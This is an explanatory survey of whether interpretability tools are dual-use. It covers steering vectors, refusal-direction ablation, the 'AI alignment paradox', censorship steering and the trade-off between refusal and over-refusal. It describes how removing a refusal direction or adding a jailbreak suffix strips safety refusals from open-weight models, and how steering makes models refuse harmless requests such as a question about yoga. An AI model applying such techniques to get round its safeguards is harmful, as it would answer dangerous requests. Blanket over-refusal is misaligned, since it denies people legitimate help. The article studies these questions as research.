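# Symmetry of control: whether interpretability tools are inherently dual-use

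## The claim and the tools it concerns

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Researchers look for where a network represents a concept or produces a behaviour, many of them hoping to make AI systems safer. For example, a developer who can find the part of a language model that makes it refuse dangerous requests might be able to make that part more reliable. The symmetry claim, an objection to this hope, is that any method able to locate and strengthen a safe behaviour can equally weaken it. Tools with that property are dual-use, meaning that they serve both protective and harmful ends.

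People state the claim at different strengths. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call its techniques "inherently dual-use". They argue that steering, which changes a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals, can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it, but they do not think this justifies restricting the research. The ethics statement of *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a paper on making models safer, says more cautiously that the same intervention with its sign reversed "may increase unsafe behavior". West and Aydin (2024) make a stronger claim than either in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, arguing that the better aligned a model is, the easier its alignment is to reverse. Whether "may" or "as easily" is more accurate is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between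 tools.

### From activations to a direction

A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which alters it. The weights determine how each layer alters the list, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes anew for each input. Each layer may have thousands of activations for each word or fragment, which can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to a widely held hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so moving the point in a particular direction could make the text more cheerful, for example, or the answer more evasive.

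The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Researchers run the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite, record the activations, average each set and take the difference:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{refuse}} - \bar{a}_{\text{comply}}$$

The examples should differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of multiple-choice items that differed only in the answer letter. The subtraction cancels out the content of the question, and averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the remaining noise.

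Refusal is the standard example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models and compared their average activations on harmful instructions, which they mostly refuse, with those on harmless ones, which they mostly answer. In each model they found one direction that, when removed from the activations, made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests and, when added, made it refuse harmless ones as well. One model, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

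Later work has complicated this picture without overturning it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) confirms that a single direction is enough to control the refusals that come from safety training, but finds that removing the directions for those refusals has little effect on refusals in other contexts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a stronger push towards refusal makes models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Strengthening the direction therefore increases refusal, which is not quite the same as making a model safer. Removing refusals seems to involve less of a trade-off, since Arditi and colleagues found that it had little effect on the models' other capabilities.

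### Tools that read and tools that write

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations, which amounts to measuring how far they lie along some direction. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples and then use it to tell, for instance, whether a text contains a false statement. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

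Steering changes the activations while the model runs, by adding a multiple of the vector:

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets which way the push goes. Ablation removes a component of the activations altogether. Where the component is a direction, and u is that direction scaled to length one, the operation is

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

after which the activations carry no trace of where they stood along u.

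The symmetry claim is intuitive mainly because of the first of these two formulas. The formula applies in the same way whether α is positive or negative, so anyone who has computed v for one purpose can also use it for the opposite one. Ablation erases a component rather than reversing it, so its effect depends on what that component did. Ablating a direction that carries refusal removes refusals, and ablating one that carries flattery removes flattery, if all goes well.

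Subtracting a steering vector instead of adding it reverses the behaviour only roughly, though. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, with 50 fresh multiple-choice questions for each. Without steering, the model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the refusal vector raised this to 0.86 and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. Subtraction, the direction an attacker would use, moved the score further, but the score also had more room to fall (0.78) than to rise (0.22). As shares of that room, the two shifts were similar, at about 28 per cent for subtraction and 36 per cent for addition. For five of the other behaviours, addition moved the score more than subtraction did. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, rose by 0.26 and fell by 0.12. The seventh behaviour, sycophancy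 (telling users what they want to hear), came out slightly below the baseline even when the researchers added the vector that should have raised it. With 50 questions per behaviour, the smaller differences may be noise.

Knowledge editing instead changes the model's weights so that it states a different fact, for example that the Eiffel Tower stands in another city. The usual methods search for the component that contributes most to the model's recall of the fact, then compute a small change to its weights. The change is permanent, whereas a steering vector works only while it is being added. The person doing the editing chooses the new fact rather than flipping a sign, and nothing in the procedure checks whether that fact is true. Barez and colleagues therefore consider these methods equally good at correcting errors and planting misinformation, and add that more precise editing makes an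 undetected attack more likely.

Probes read from a model, while steering, ablation and knowledge editing write to it. The division goes back at least to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which distinguished "representation reading" from "representation control". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of later work, treats the two as successive steps, in which researchers first locate a representation and then use it to change the model's behaviour.

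That order matters for the symmetry claim because a tool that only reads doesn't change the model, so it can't strengthen or weaken a safe behaviour by itself. But its results can feed a tool that writes. For example, the weights of a simple probe form a vector, and researchers have used such vectors for steering. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a paper about standards of evidence in interpretability, lists both sharper localisation and sharper intervention in its impact statement as things that could help people target a model's weaknesses. Whether a tool writes therefore doesn't determine how much useful information it reveals to such people in practice.

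### Auditing and verification

Auditing means inspecting a model to find out whether it has an undesired property, such as a hidden objective or a backdoor (a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off). Verification means establishing, by proof or an equivalent guarantee, that a model has a stated property. Both are goals, which people pursue with whatever tools work. For auditing, Barez and colleagues recommend probes, automated pipelines run by language models, and behavioural testing, which does not require looking inside the model.

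An auditor may also need to write to a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an automated agent that investigates whether a model is concealing a gender bias. The agent trains a probe to see whether the activations contain information about gender, turns the probe into a steering vector, and checks whether shifting the activations along that vector changes the model's answers. A change is evidence that the model was using the information. The agent alters the activations to test a hypothesis and can discard the altered activations afterwards.

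The two goals look like exceptions to the symmetry because their results cannot be reversed to control a model. A steering vector still works as an intervention when its sign is reversed, but reversing an audit's conclusion only makes it wrong, and a proof that a model never does something cannot be reversed to make the model do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes interpretability as a source of evidence about whether a system is trustworthy. Yet its example of what the techniques might do is to characterise harmful concepts inside a model and intervene on them, which involves both reading and writing. A report that locates a hidden objective may also help someone who wants to protect that objective or plant one. Auditing could therefore be one-sided as a goal while its methods and by-products are dual-use.

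Auditing and verification also differ in how much they can guarantee. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that covers 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception. One could still exist in the other 70 per cent, so they want the audit report to state what was covered. A proof that holds for every input in a specified range would leave no such gap within that range, which is a large part of its appeal, but it would not cover other inputs or properties.

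### Who can use the tools

Probing, steering, ablation and knowledge editing all need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations, not just its outputs. The developer of a closed model has this access, but an ordinary user does not. West and Aydin noted in 2024 that it was usually unavailable for the most popular models, such as those behind ChatGPT. So although steering is reversible, a user cannot counter a developer's steering towards refusal by applying the same vector with the opposite sign.

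Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so everyone has white-box access to it. Every tool in this section is then available to anyone with the hardware and skill to use it, including people who want to remove the safeguards. The developer also loses control over anything outside the weights. Arditi and colleagues point out that an attacker with full access can simply leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Whoever runs the model can also leave out a protective steering vector or a monitoring probe. The consequences of publishing a way to strengthen refusal therefore depend on who holds the weights of the models it works on.

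Attackers who can't inspect a closed model can still use findings from people who study model internals. Barez and colleagues warn that if the internal features a monitor relies on become public, attackers may construct inputs that avoid activating them. This takes more work than flipping a sign, and it succeeds only if the published finding holds for the model under attack.

### A different worry: faster capabilities

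The symmetry claim is different from the fear that understanding networks better will help people build more powerful ones, though the two are easy to confuse. Understanding a system often makes it easier to improve, as biology has done for medicine, and neural networks are not obviously an exception. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports interpretability research but asks researchers to keep private any understanding that could significantly advance capabilities. He guessed at the time that the field was not close to such insights, but expected it to reach them before it had succeeded well enough to matter for safety. The common reply is that these spillovers are small. Progress in AI has owed far more to broad ideas and trial and error than to the study of particular networks, and one commenter under Soares's post had seen only two papers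 in which interpretability results led to better language models. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that their own methods do not broadly improve a model's general capabilities, because they adjust its behaviour while leaving the underlying model fixed. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of faster progress, at least for tools of that kind, but it does not address the symmetry claim, because a method that adds nothing to a model's abilities can still push its behaviour towards harm.

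## The AI alignment paradox: why a better-aligned model might be easier to reverse

The symmetry claim is about tools, but how well a model is aligned might also affect how easily it can be reversed. Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably must also make it better at telling them from harmless ones. West and Aydin argue that an adversary can reverse whatever marks this difference inside the model, so that "more virtuous AI may be more easily made vicious", which they call the AI alignment paradox. Their article is an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM* and relies on sketched examples rather than experiments.

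### The argument and three ways to exploit it

People often define an AI system's good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the aim of one of its training methods as "harmlessness". A model that learns to be good in this sense also has to learn what is bad. At first, the difference between good and bad answers may be mixed up with differences of topic, style and much else, but alignment training isolates it. West and Aydin think an adversary may then be able to reverse the model's behaviour along this one dimension without changing anything else about it.

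They describe three ways to reverse a model's alignment. An adversary can change the model's activations, for example by adding a steering vector. An adversary can also change the prompt, as in a jailbreak, which is written to make a model break its rules. Or the adversary can let the model answer normally and have a second model rewrite the answer to fit other values. Only changing the activations requires access to the model's internals, so jailbreaks and rewriting would remain possible even if interpretability research stopped.

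For jailbreaks, the argument is a dilemma. West and Aydin cite theoretical work according to which a long enough prompt can amplify any tendency to misbehave that remains in a model, however small. But if the paradox is right, the closer training gets to removing that tendency completely, the more sharply the model distinguishes good from bad, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Their argument about rewriting is that a well-aligned model is very good at correcting slanted text, so an adversary could train the second model on those corrections in reverse. The adversary wouldn't need to alter the aligned model, so nothing its developer did to its internals would prevent this. This seems the weakest case for the paradox, though, because slanted and neutral versions of the same story are easy to find elsewhere.

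West and Aydin illustrate steering with a diagram that represents the model's internal states as points on a plane, some leading to misaligned answers and others to acceptable ones. In the strongly aligned model, the two groups are far apart, and one fixed shift moves points from the acceptable group into the misaligned one. In the weakly aligned model, the groups overlap, and the same kind of shift often fails to do this. West and Aydin drew the points to explain the idea and did not measure them in a network. The diagram therefore shows what would follow if alignment training pulled the groups apart, but not whether it does.

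### How the paradox differs from the symmetry claim

The symmetry claim is about what one tool can do to one model, whereas the paradox is the prediction that a better-aligned model will be easier to reverse than a less aligned one. Either could be true without the other. A steering vector might work in both directions on every model and still have to be larger, or do more damage, in a better-aligned one. If the answers of well-aligned models turned out to be especially easy to rewrite, that would support the paradox without involving any interpretability tool.

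West and Aydin say that better alignment "may" make reversal easier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a later critique of alignment research, drops that qualification when it summarises them as arguing that a sharper separation of good from bad "makes it easier" to invert. "Easier" could mean that a smaller change is enough, that the change does less damage to the model's other abilities, or that the adversary needs less skill, and one can hold without the others.

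Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) raise a related worry that involves no reversal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, they argue that a very capable AI system that faithfully pursues its users' goals would also be a powerful instrument for users with catastrophic goals. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, but that techniques that don't are possible in principle. If they are right, the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse comes from particular methods, not from alignment as such. The paradox may likewise hold for only some training methods, and West and Aydin limit it to "today's mainstream" research.

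### The four premises of the symmetry claim

The weaker symmetry claim is easier to assess once its premises are separate:

1. **Location.** Researchers can find where a model represents a safe behaviour.
2. **Leverage.** Changing what they found changes the behaviour.
3. **Reversal.** The opposite change has the opposite effect, to a comparable extent.
4. **Access.** Someone who wants the opposite effect is able to make that change.

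If any of these premises fails, the conclusion doesn't follow. Outsiders lack access when the model is closed. Some studies of knowledge editing have found that leverage can fail even when location succeeds. Reversal seems the most secure premise, because it follows from leverage in the simplest mathematical model of steering.

Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse depends on a score z, which is a weighted sum of its activations h:

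$$z = w \cdot h$$

Here w contains the weight that each activation gets. Adding α times a steering vector v to the activations gives

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

so the score changes by α(w·v). This amount is the same for every input, since h doesn't appear in it, and replacing α by −α changes the score by exactly as much in the other direction. If a push one way has any effect on the score, the opposite push has the opposite effect.

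The term w·v measures how well the direction researchers found, v, lines up with the direction the model uses, w. Researchers could find a v that perfectly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests but lies at right angles to w. Then w·v is zero, and no amount of steering along v changes the score.

In real networks, the layers after the intervention transform the altered activations nonlinearly, so the derivation is a good approximation for small pushes but becomes less accurate as they grow. A large enough push in either direction usually just makes the output incoherent.

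Ablation behaves differently even in the linear model. Ablating a direction u of length one changes the score by

$$-(h \cdot u)(w \cdot u)$$

which does depend on the input: the change is large for activations that lie far along u and zero for those with no component along it. And because ablation discards information, it has no exact mirror image: someone can ablate refusal to weaken it, but cannot strengthen refusal by ablating it in reverse. Still, to ablate a direction one has to know it, and anyone who knows it can also add it. So the operation is one-way, but the knowledge behind it is not.

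### A worked example with invented numbers

A score has to become a probability before it describes behaviour. A common choice is the logistic function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which turns a score of 0 into 50 per cent and approaches 0 or 100 per cent at the extremes. Consider an imaginary model whose score on harmful requests is 4, so that it refuses 98.2 per cent of them. A defender adds 4 to the score, or an attacker subtracts 4.

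| Change to the score | New score | Requests refused | Requests answered, per million | Average attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 50% | 500,000 | 2 |
| none | 4 | 98.2% | about 18,000 | about 56 |
| +4 | 8 | 99.97% | about 335 | about 2,980 |

The attacker and the defender shift the score by the same amount, but the attacker's push lowers the refusal rate by 48 percentage points, while the defender's raises it by less than 2. The model was already mostly safe, so its refusal rate had much more room to fall than to rise.

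Counting attempts gives a different comparison. Suppose that someone who can't steer the model keeps repeating a harmful request, and that each attempt is independent. The defender's push multiplies the average number of attempts this person needs by about 54, while the attacker's push divides it by about 28. So a protective push that hardly affects the refusal rate can still be worth having against persistent users of a closed model. It is worth much less against someone who has the weights and can therefore leave it out.

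The same model shows what the paradox requires. The push that brings refusal down to 50 per cent is

$$\alpha = -\frac{z}{w \cdot v}$$

Better alignment increases z, which by itself makes reversal harder. At the same w·v, a model with z = 4 needs twice the push of a model with z = 2. For the better-aligned model to need a smaller push, its w·v would have to be more than twice as large. This could happen, but West and Aydin don't show that it does.

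A better version of the argument is a claim about side effects, which researchers could test. A person with the weights can freely increase α, the size of the push, until it begins to damage the rest of the model's behaviour. If alignment training separates good from bad cleanly, even a large push along the direction that separates them may disturb little else.

### Evidence on the two halves of the paradox

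The paradox is that alignment training sharpens the separation between good and bad, and a sharper separation is easier to invert. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for the sharpening in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. For each weight in a model, they estimated how much the model relied on it to produce harmful answers and how much for ordinary tasks. They then set the weights that mattered only for harmful answers to zero, roughly one in 100,000 or fewer. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and kept most of their general abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

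In every model family they compared, this operation worked better on models that had undergone alignment training: it removed more harmful behaviour for a given loss of ability. The researchers also followed the open model OLMo 3 through its stages of training. The separation increased gradually, and it began to extend beyond refusal only at the stage where the model learned to prefer aligned answers to misaligned ones. They acknowledge that the effects of alignment training are hard to distinguish from those of more training in general. But a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, without explicit alignment training, showed no separation once they had disabled its refusals.

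Their results fit the inversion half less well. The researchers used the separation to make models safer by deleting weights, which can't be inverted by reversing a sign. Their scores also identify weights that suppress harmful answers, which the researchers left alone, so the same scores could be used to make a model less safe. More importantly, they found that the weights behind harmful answers and the weights behind refusals are largely different, and that damaging either set leaves the other function mostly intact. West and Aydin's argument is simplest if a model has a single dimension running from good to bad, and these models seem to have at least two. When the researchers removed a model's refusals as well as its harmful-answer weights, it often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability to give such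 answers, so someone with the weights could undo much of the protection, but only by retraining the model, which takes more work than reversing a sign.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested more directly whether a cleaner separation makes a behaviour easier to steer. They define the entanglement of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction and the direction of any other concept:

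$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where every v has length one. The lower this number is, the less a push along one direction disturbs the others. In a toy network, entanglement fell as the network saw more examples of the concept. The researchers then trained several copies of a small language model on ordinary web text with different amounts of material from 4chan, an online forum with a great deal of abusive content. In the copy with the most 4chan text, probes could detect toxicity more accurately than in the copy with none, which suggests that the model represented it more clearly.

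Without steering, the copy trained with 10 per cent toxic data scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one benchmark, compared with 41.4 for the copy trained on clean data. Weak steering away from toxicity reduced these scores to 16.3 and 36.3, so the copy that had seen more toxic text became much less toxic than the other. Both copies lost about the same small amount of their ability to predict ordinary text. The advantage of toxic training data was less consistent with stronger steering. On a second benchmark, the two copies reached similar levels of toxicity with a similar loss of predictive ability.

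This supports the idea that a clearly separated behaviour is easier to control, but only for steering away from toxicity, because the researchers never steered the models towards it. The separation also came from bad examples early in training, not from alignment. If the separation helps attackers too, then teaching a model to recognise bad behaviour would create the vulnerability even if nobody aligned the model afterwards.

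In the same study, Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would produce harmful answers. It succeeded on 80 per cent of requests with the clean copy and 82 per cent with the copy that had seen toxic text. If a clearer internal distinction made a model much easier to jailbreak, the gap should have been larger, although a test with 200 requests could have missed a modest effect. With strong protective steering, the success rate fell to 46 per cent for the clean copy and 38.5 per cent for the copy with the clearer distinction.

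Evidence about ordinary persuasion points away from the paradox. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave models 20 business dilemmas with two options each and tried to reverse their recommendations by changing the context, for instance by describing a crisis. The test included a version of Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, and the trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation. Park also calculates how far a model's behaviour has to move before it stops favouring an option. If it recommends that option with probability p, the minimum shift, in a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is

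$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

This gives 0.51 for a model that favours the option 90 per cent of the time, 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent. The formula is only arithmetic, and an especially effective prompt might cover the larger distance easily. Park also used legitimate business reasons rather than jailbreaks. Still, by this measure better alignment means more resistance to reversal, as a higher z did in the invented example.

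Alignment training therefore probably sharpens the separation, which probably makes steering easier. Whether an adversary benefits on balance remains open. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would steer successive versions of one model towards harmful answers and compare the damage to their other abilities at the same level of harm.

If West and Aydin are right, one remedy is to make good and bad harder to separate. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), which West co-wrote, proposes rewriting the training data so that a model learns values together with facts and skills from the start. For example, the data might present a textbook as something a student reads with a trusted teacher. The hope is that nobody could then remove the values without also losing the abilities. The paper presents this as food for thought and reports no experiments.

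Aydin and colleagues' proposal to entangle values with skills conflicts with the advice of Li and colleagues, who recommend making undesirable behaviour more separable so that developers can suppress it. Orgad and colleagues also hope to build defences on this separation. Entanglement would make both uses harder, so developers would give up some control in exchange for a model that is harder to subvert. They would also find it harder to correct a mistaken choice of values.

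### Whose idea of safe

West and Aydin's main example is political. A model might answer a question about Vladimir Putin favourably, neutrally or critically. Adding a certain vector to its activations makes a neutral answer more favourable, and subtracting the vector makes it more critical. The example illustrates the symmetry claim well, but the paradox less well. If the neutral answer is the aligned one, an adversary who wants a favourable answer has to move the model away from the middle of the scale, not reverse it. A model could also learn the difference between praise and criticism of a politician from ordinary text, without any alignment training.

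The example does show that "safe" and "aligned" are relative terms. West and Aydin say in a note that by misaligning a model they mean realigning it to opposing values, and that they don't mean to endorse either side. In practice, "aligned" means aligned with the developer's values. When Park asked models to rank the interests of groups such as employees and shareholders, alignment training changed the models' priorities instead of evening them out. A company that uses such a model inherits those priorities.

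Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied a case in which many people would want to weaken a model's refusals. They use "censorship" neutrally for any restriction on what a model will say, because they think people's values determine whether they call a restriction censorship or a safety measure. For eight open-weight models, they computed a vector running from compliance to refusal. Steering towards compliance on a benchmark of harmful requests reduced the average probability of refusal from 0.66–0.97, depending on the model, to 0.02–0.16. Steering towards refusal on everyday harmless requests increased it from at most 0.03 to 0.47–1.00.

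Both effects are large, partly because the researchers tested each direction on requests where the models' behavior could change a lot. The invented example instead uses the same harmful requests for both directions. Also, making a model refuse harmless requests doesn't make it safer. The result therefore shows that refusal can be both increased and reduced, but not that a defender gains as much from this control as an attacker.

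Their method also shows how steering differs from ablation. Before steering, it removes the activations' existing component along the vector, measured from a neutral point. With this removal alone, the models refused harmful requests about half the time, because it erased the signal in both directions. Only steering made them mostly comply or mostly refuse.

Cyberey and Evans then tested three small reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had produced them by training existing models to imitate its own larger one. Given 1,455 prompts on topics likely to displease the Chinese Communist Party, the models refused 25 to 44 per cent, compared with 7 to 26 per cent of harmful prompts. They also skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75 per cent of the political prompts but on at most about 5 per cent of the harmful ones. Cyberey and Evans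 call this "thought suppression", and they found a vector for it in one of the models. Steering against the vector made the model more likely to reason, and steering along it made it less likely. In one published example, the model originally declined to answer but, once steered, gave reasons why the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square is a taboo subject in China.

Cyberey and Evans point out that a dissident could use this method to get information that a government wants to suppress, and a criminal could use it to get help with a phishing attack. Both would weaken the model's refusal with the same mathematics, although the dissident is a user defending an interest and the criminal is an attacker. Likewise, strengthening refusal could protect children or tighten state censorship. Even a perfectly symmetrical tool therefore isn't necessarily neutral in its effects, which depend on which refusals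 a model has and who wants to change them.

Refusals are also only a small part of political censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, covered 646 politically sensitive topics and found that only 12 produced an error or an empty answer. Most of the suppression was in the content of the answers. Steering a model away from refusal may not remove this censorship.

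Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested this on two open-weight models, one from Nvidia and one from the Chinese Qwen family, and on versions of both from which other people had removed the refusal direction. People often choose such edited versions because they believe them to be free of political censorship. The edited Qwen no longer refused any question about 1989 and moved somewhat closer to Taiwan's position on its own status. But it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether Ko asked in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese. The edit hardly changed the Nvidia model's political answers.

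Ko also tried to steer the edited Nvidia model's political stance. The model gave answers closer to Beijing's position when the question used the simplified characters of mainland China than when it used the traditional characters of Taiwan. Ko found a direction that reliably distinguished the two scripts, but adding it made almost no difference to the answers. A different vector, built from answers that took one side or the other, did change them. On a scale from −1 to +1, adding this vector moved the model towards Taiwan's position by 0.04 to 0.06, and subtracting it moved the model away by 0.07 to 0.11. Ko attributes part of the difference to a ceiling, because the model already scored between 0.65 and 0.79, much as the model in the invented example already refused nearly everything. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a comparable feature for agreement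 with the Chinese government in two Chinese models, and tests it at both negative and positive strengths.

These effects are small and come from one heavily compressed model, tested on only eight pairs of statements. Ko is also not a neutral observer. He sits in Taiwan's parliament and used the constitution of the Republic of China to define the correct answers, and he acknowledges that any reference answer is itself a position. If he had used Beijing's position instead, the same measurements would make the first vector the attack and its negative the safeguard.

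## The refusal direction: control measured both ways

Refusal is useful for testing the symmetry claim because it is easy to count. A chat model either answers a request or declines it, and public benchmarks contain hundreds of requests that it should decline. The best-known results come from Arditi and colleagues, who could switch refusal off and on with a single direction in each of the 13 chat models they studied.

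### The original experiment

Their models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. For each model, the researchers computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used a smaller, separate set to choose one. Removing the chosen direction had to suppress refusal, adding it had to produce refusal, and the model otherwise had to change as little as possible.

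Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that works both ways and found one in every model they tested. This is good evidence that such directions exist, but much weaker evidence that a direction chosen for one purpose will serve the opposite purpose equally well. They describe their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find the direction.

The experiment tested removing the direction on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the unmodified models refused, and adding it on 100 harmless ones, which the models typically answered. This gave each intervention the most room to change the models' behaviour. Both had large effects, but the experiment can't show which is stronger, because they were tested on different requests and modified different amounts of the network.

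A second benchmark, with 159 kinds of harmful request, shows roughly how much refusal the models lost. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 7 to 10 per cent of these requests before the researchers removed the direction and to 78 to 84 per cent afterwards. Three Llama 2 models went from less than 1 per cent to between 4 and 23 per cent with their default system prompt, and to between 61 and 80 per cent without it. So some of Llama 2's caution depended on written instructions and survived the loss of the direction. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and the Qwen prompt hardly any, but further analysis suggested that this difference doesn't fully explain the gap between the two families.

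Losing refusal had little effect on the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions are about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so a model that no longer refuses might well answer them differently.

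Arditi and colleagues also studied a jailbreak that adds apparently meaningless text to the end of a harmful request. In the smallest model, this text strongly suppressed the refusal direction and made the activations resemble those for harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. They examined only one such text in one model, but the result suggests that people who can't see a model's activations may still be able to weaken the refusal direction through the prompt.

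People could already strip refusals from open-weight models by training them further, but Arditi and colleagues' method is simpler and costs less than five dollars in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. They concede that this "marginally lowers the bar", but believe that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models". They add that misuse could become a significant risk as models grow more capable, and that policymakers need to know how fragile current safeguards are. Their argument is about how much danger the paper adds, and doesn't imply that open-weight models were safe before.

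### Why strengthening refusal is not the same as strengthening safety

Suppressing refusal on harmful requests makes a model less safe. The opposite intervention made the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), which is hard to call safer.

Arditi and colleagues admit that they don't know what their direction represents. It might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. This is plausible, since they computed it by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, not refusals with answers. It would also explain why the model's refusal to discuss yoga cited danger. If so, adding the direction makes a model misjudge harmless requests as harmful.

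*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measures the cost of strengthening with a test set built for the purpose. It contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and in each group the unmodified model had refused 50 and answered 50. If R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and O the share of harmless ones, its accuracy is

$$A = \frac{R + (1 - O)}{2}$$

which starts at 50 per cent. Steering improves accuracy only if R rises by more than O. The researchers steered three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along 11 directions each. In 30 of these 33 cases, the model ended up refusing at least 90 per cent of the harmful requests and at least 90 per cent of the harmless ones. Accuracy stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent throughout. The models refused much more often, but they were no better at choosing what to refuse.

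The linear model of steering predicts this, because adding a constant vector shifts every request's score equally. The shift doesn't change how requests rank against each other, so it has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold. Suppose a language model refuses every request that scores above 0, and a disguised harmful request scores −1. A shift large enough to make the model refuse that request will also make it refuse every harmless request that scores above −1. Steering can therefore reduce either the number of harmful requests answered or the number of harmless requests refused, but not both. The measured accuracies are close to what the linear model predicts.

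A developer trying to make a model safer wants it to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. An attacker usually just wants the model to answer harmful requests, and doesn't mind if it also answers all the harmless ones.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety, and the 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* correspond to different reasons. Six come from safety and content policies, on subjects such as hate speech, crime and professional advice. Four come from requests that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, such as seeing an image. One comes from harmless requests that models wrongly refuse as dangerous.

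These directions differ. The researchers compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the other directions.

Steering along any of these directions still gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The one for incomplete requests made it say tersely that it didn't understand, and the one for requests that treat it as human made it stress that it was an AI. Some safety directions produced moral judgements and others legal warnings.

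The trade-offs are similar partly because the researchers steered so strongly. Once a model refuses almost everything, the directions can't differ much in their effects. Refusal also rose somewhat more gradually along the directions unrelated to safety. So the result shows that all 11 directions can produce blanket refusal, but not that they are interchangeable at every steering strength.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the directions share. This second network breaks activations down into a few active features from a large set. Some features were active in all kinds of refusal, and many others in only one or a few. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of shared and specialised features.

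Removal depended on this core more than addition did. When the researchers removed any one of the 11 directions, Gemma still refused at least 86 per cent of the harmful requests it had refused before, and Llama 3 at least 61 per cent. Qwen's results varied more, and removing one direction reversed anywhere from almost none to 74 per cent of its refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals in the three models. So in this study, almost any of the directions could produce refusal but few were enough to remove it when taken out alone, the opposite of what one would expect if weakening were always easier.

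The exact figures call for some caution. According to the paper's text, removing a direction for general safety refusals makes refusal collapse on safety-related prompts. But on the pooled test, removing it reversed only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals. That result is hard to reconcile with the text or with the large effects that Arditi and colleagues reported.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* shows another limit to removal. It compares refusals that come from safety training with refusals that come from a model's instructions. For example, a model told to refuse everything will decline to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. The researchers tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and counted an intervention as successful only if the response was still coherent.

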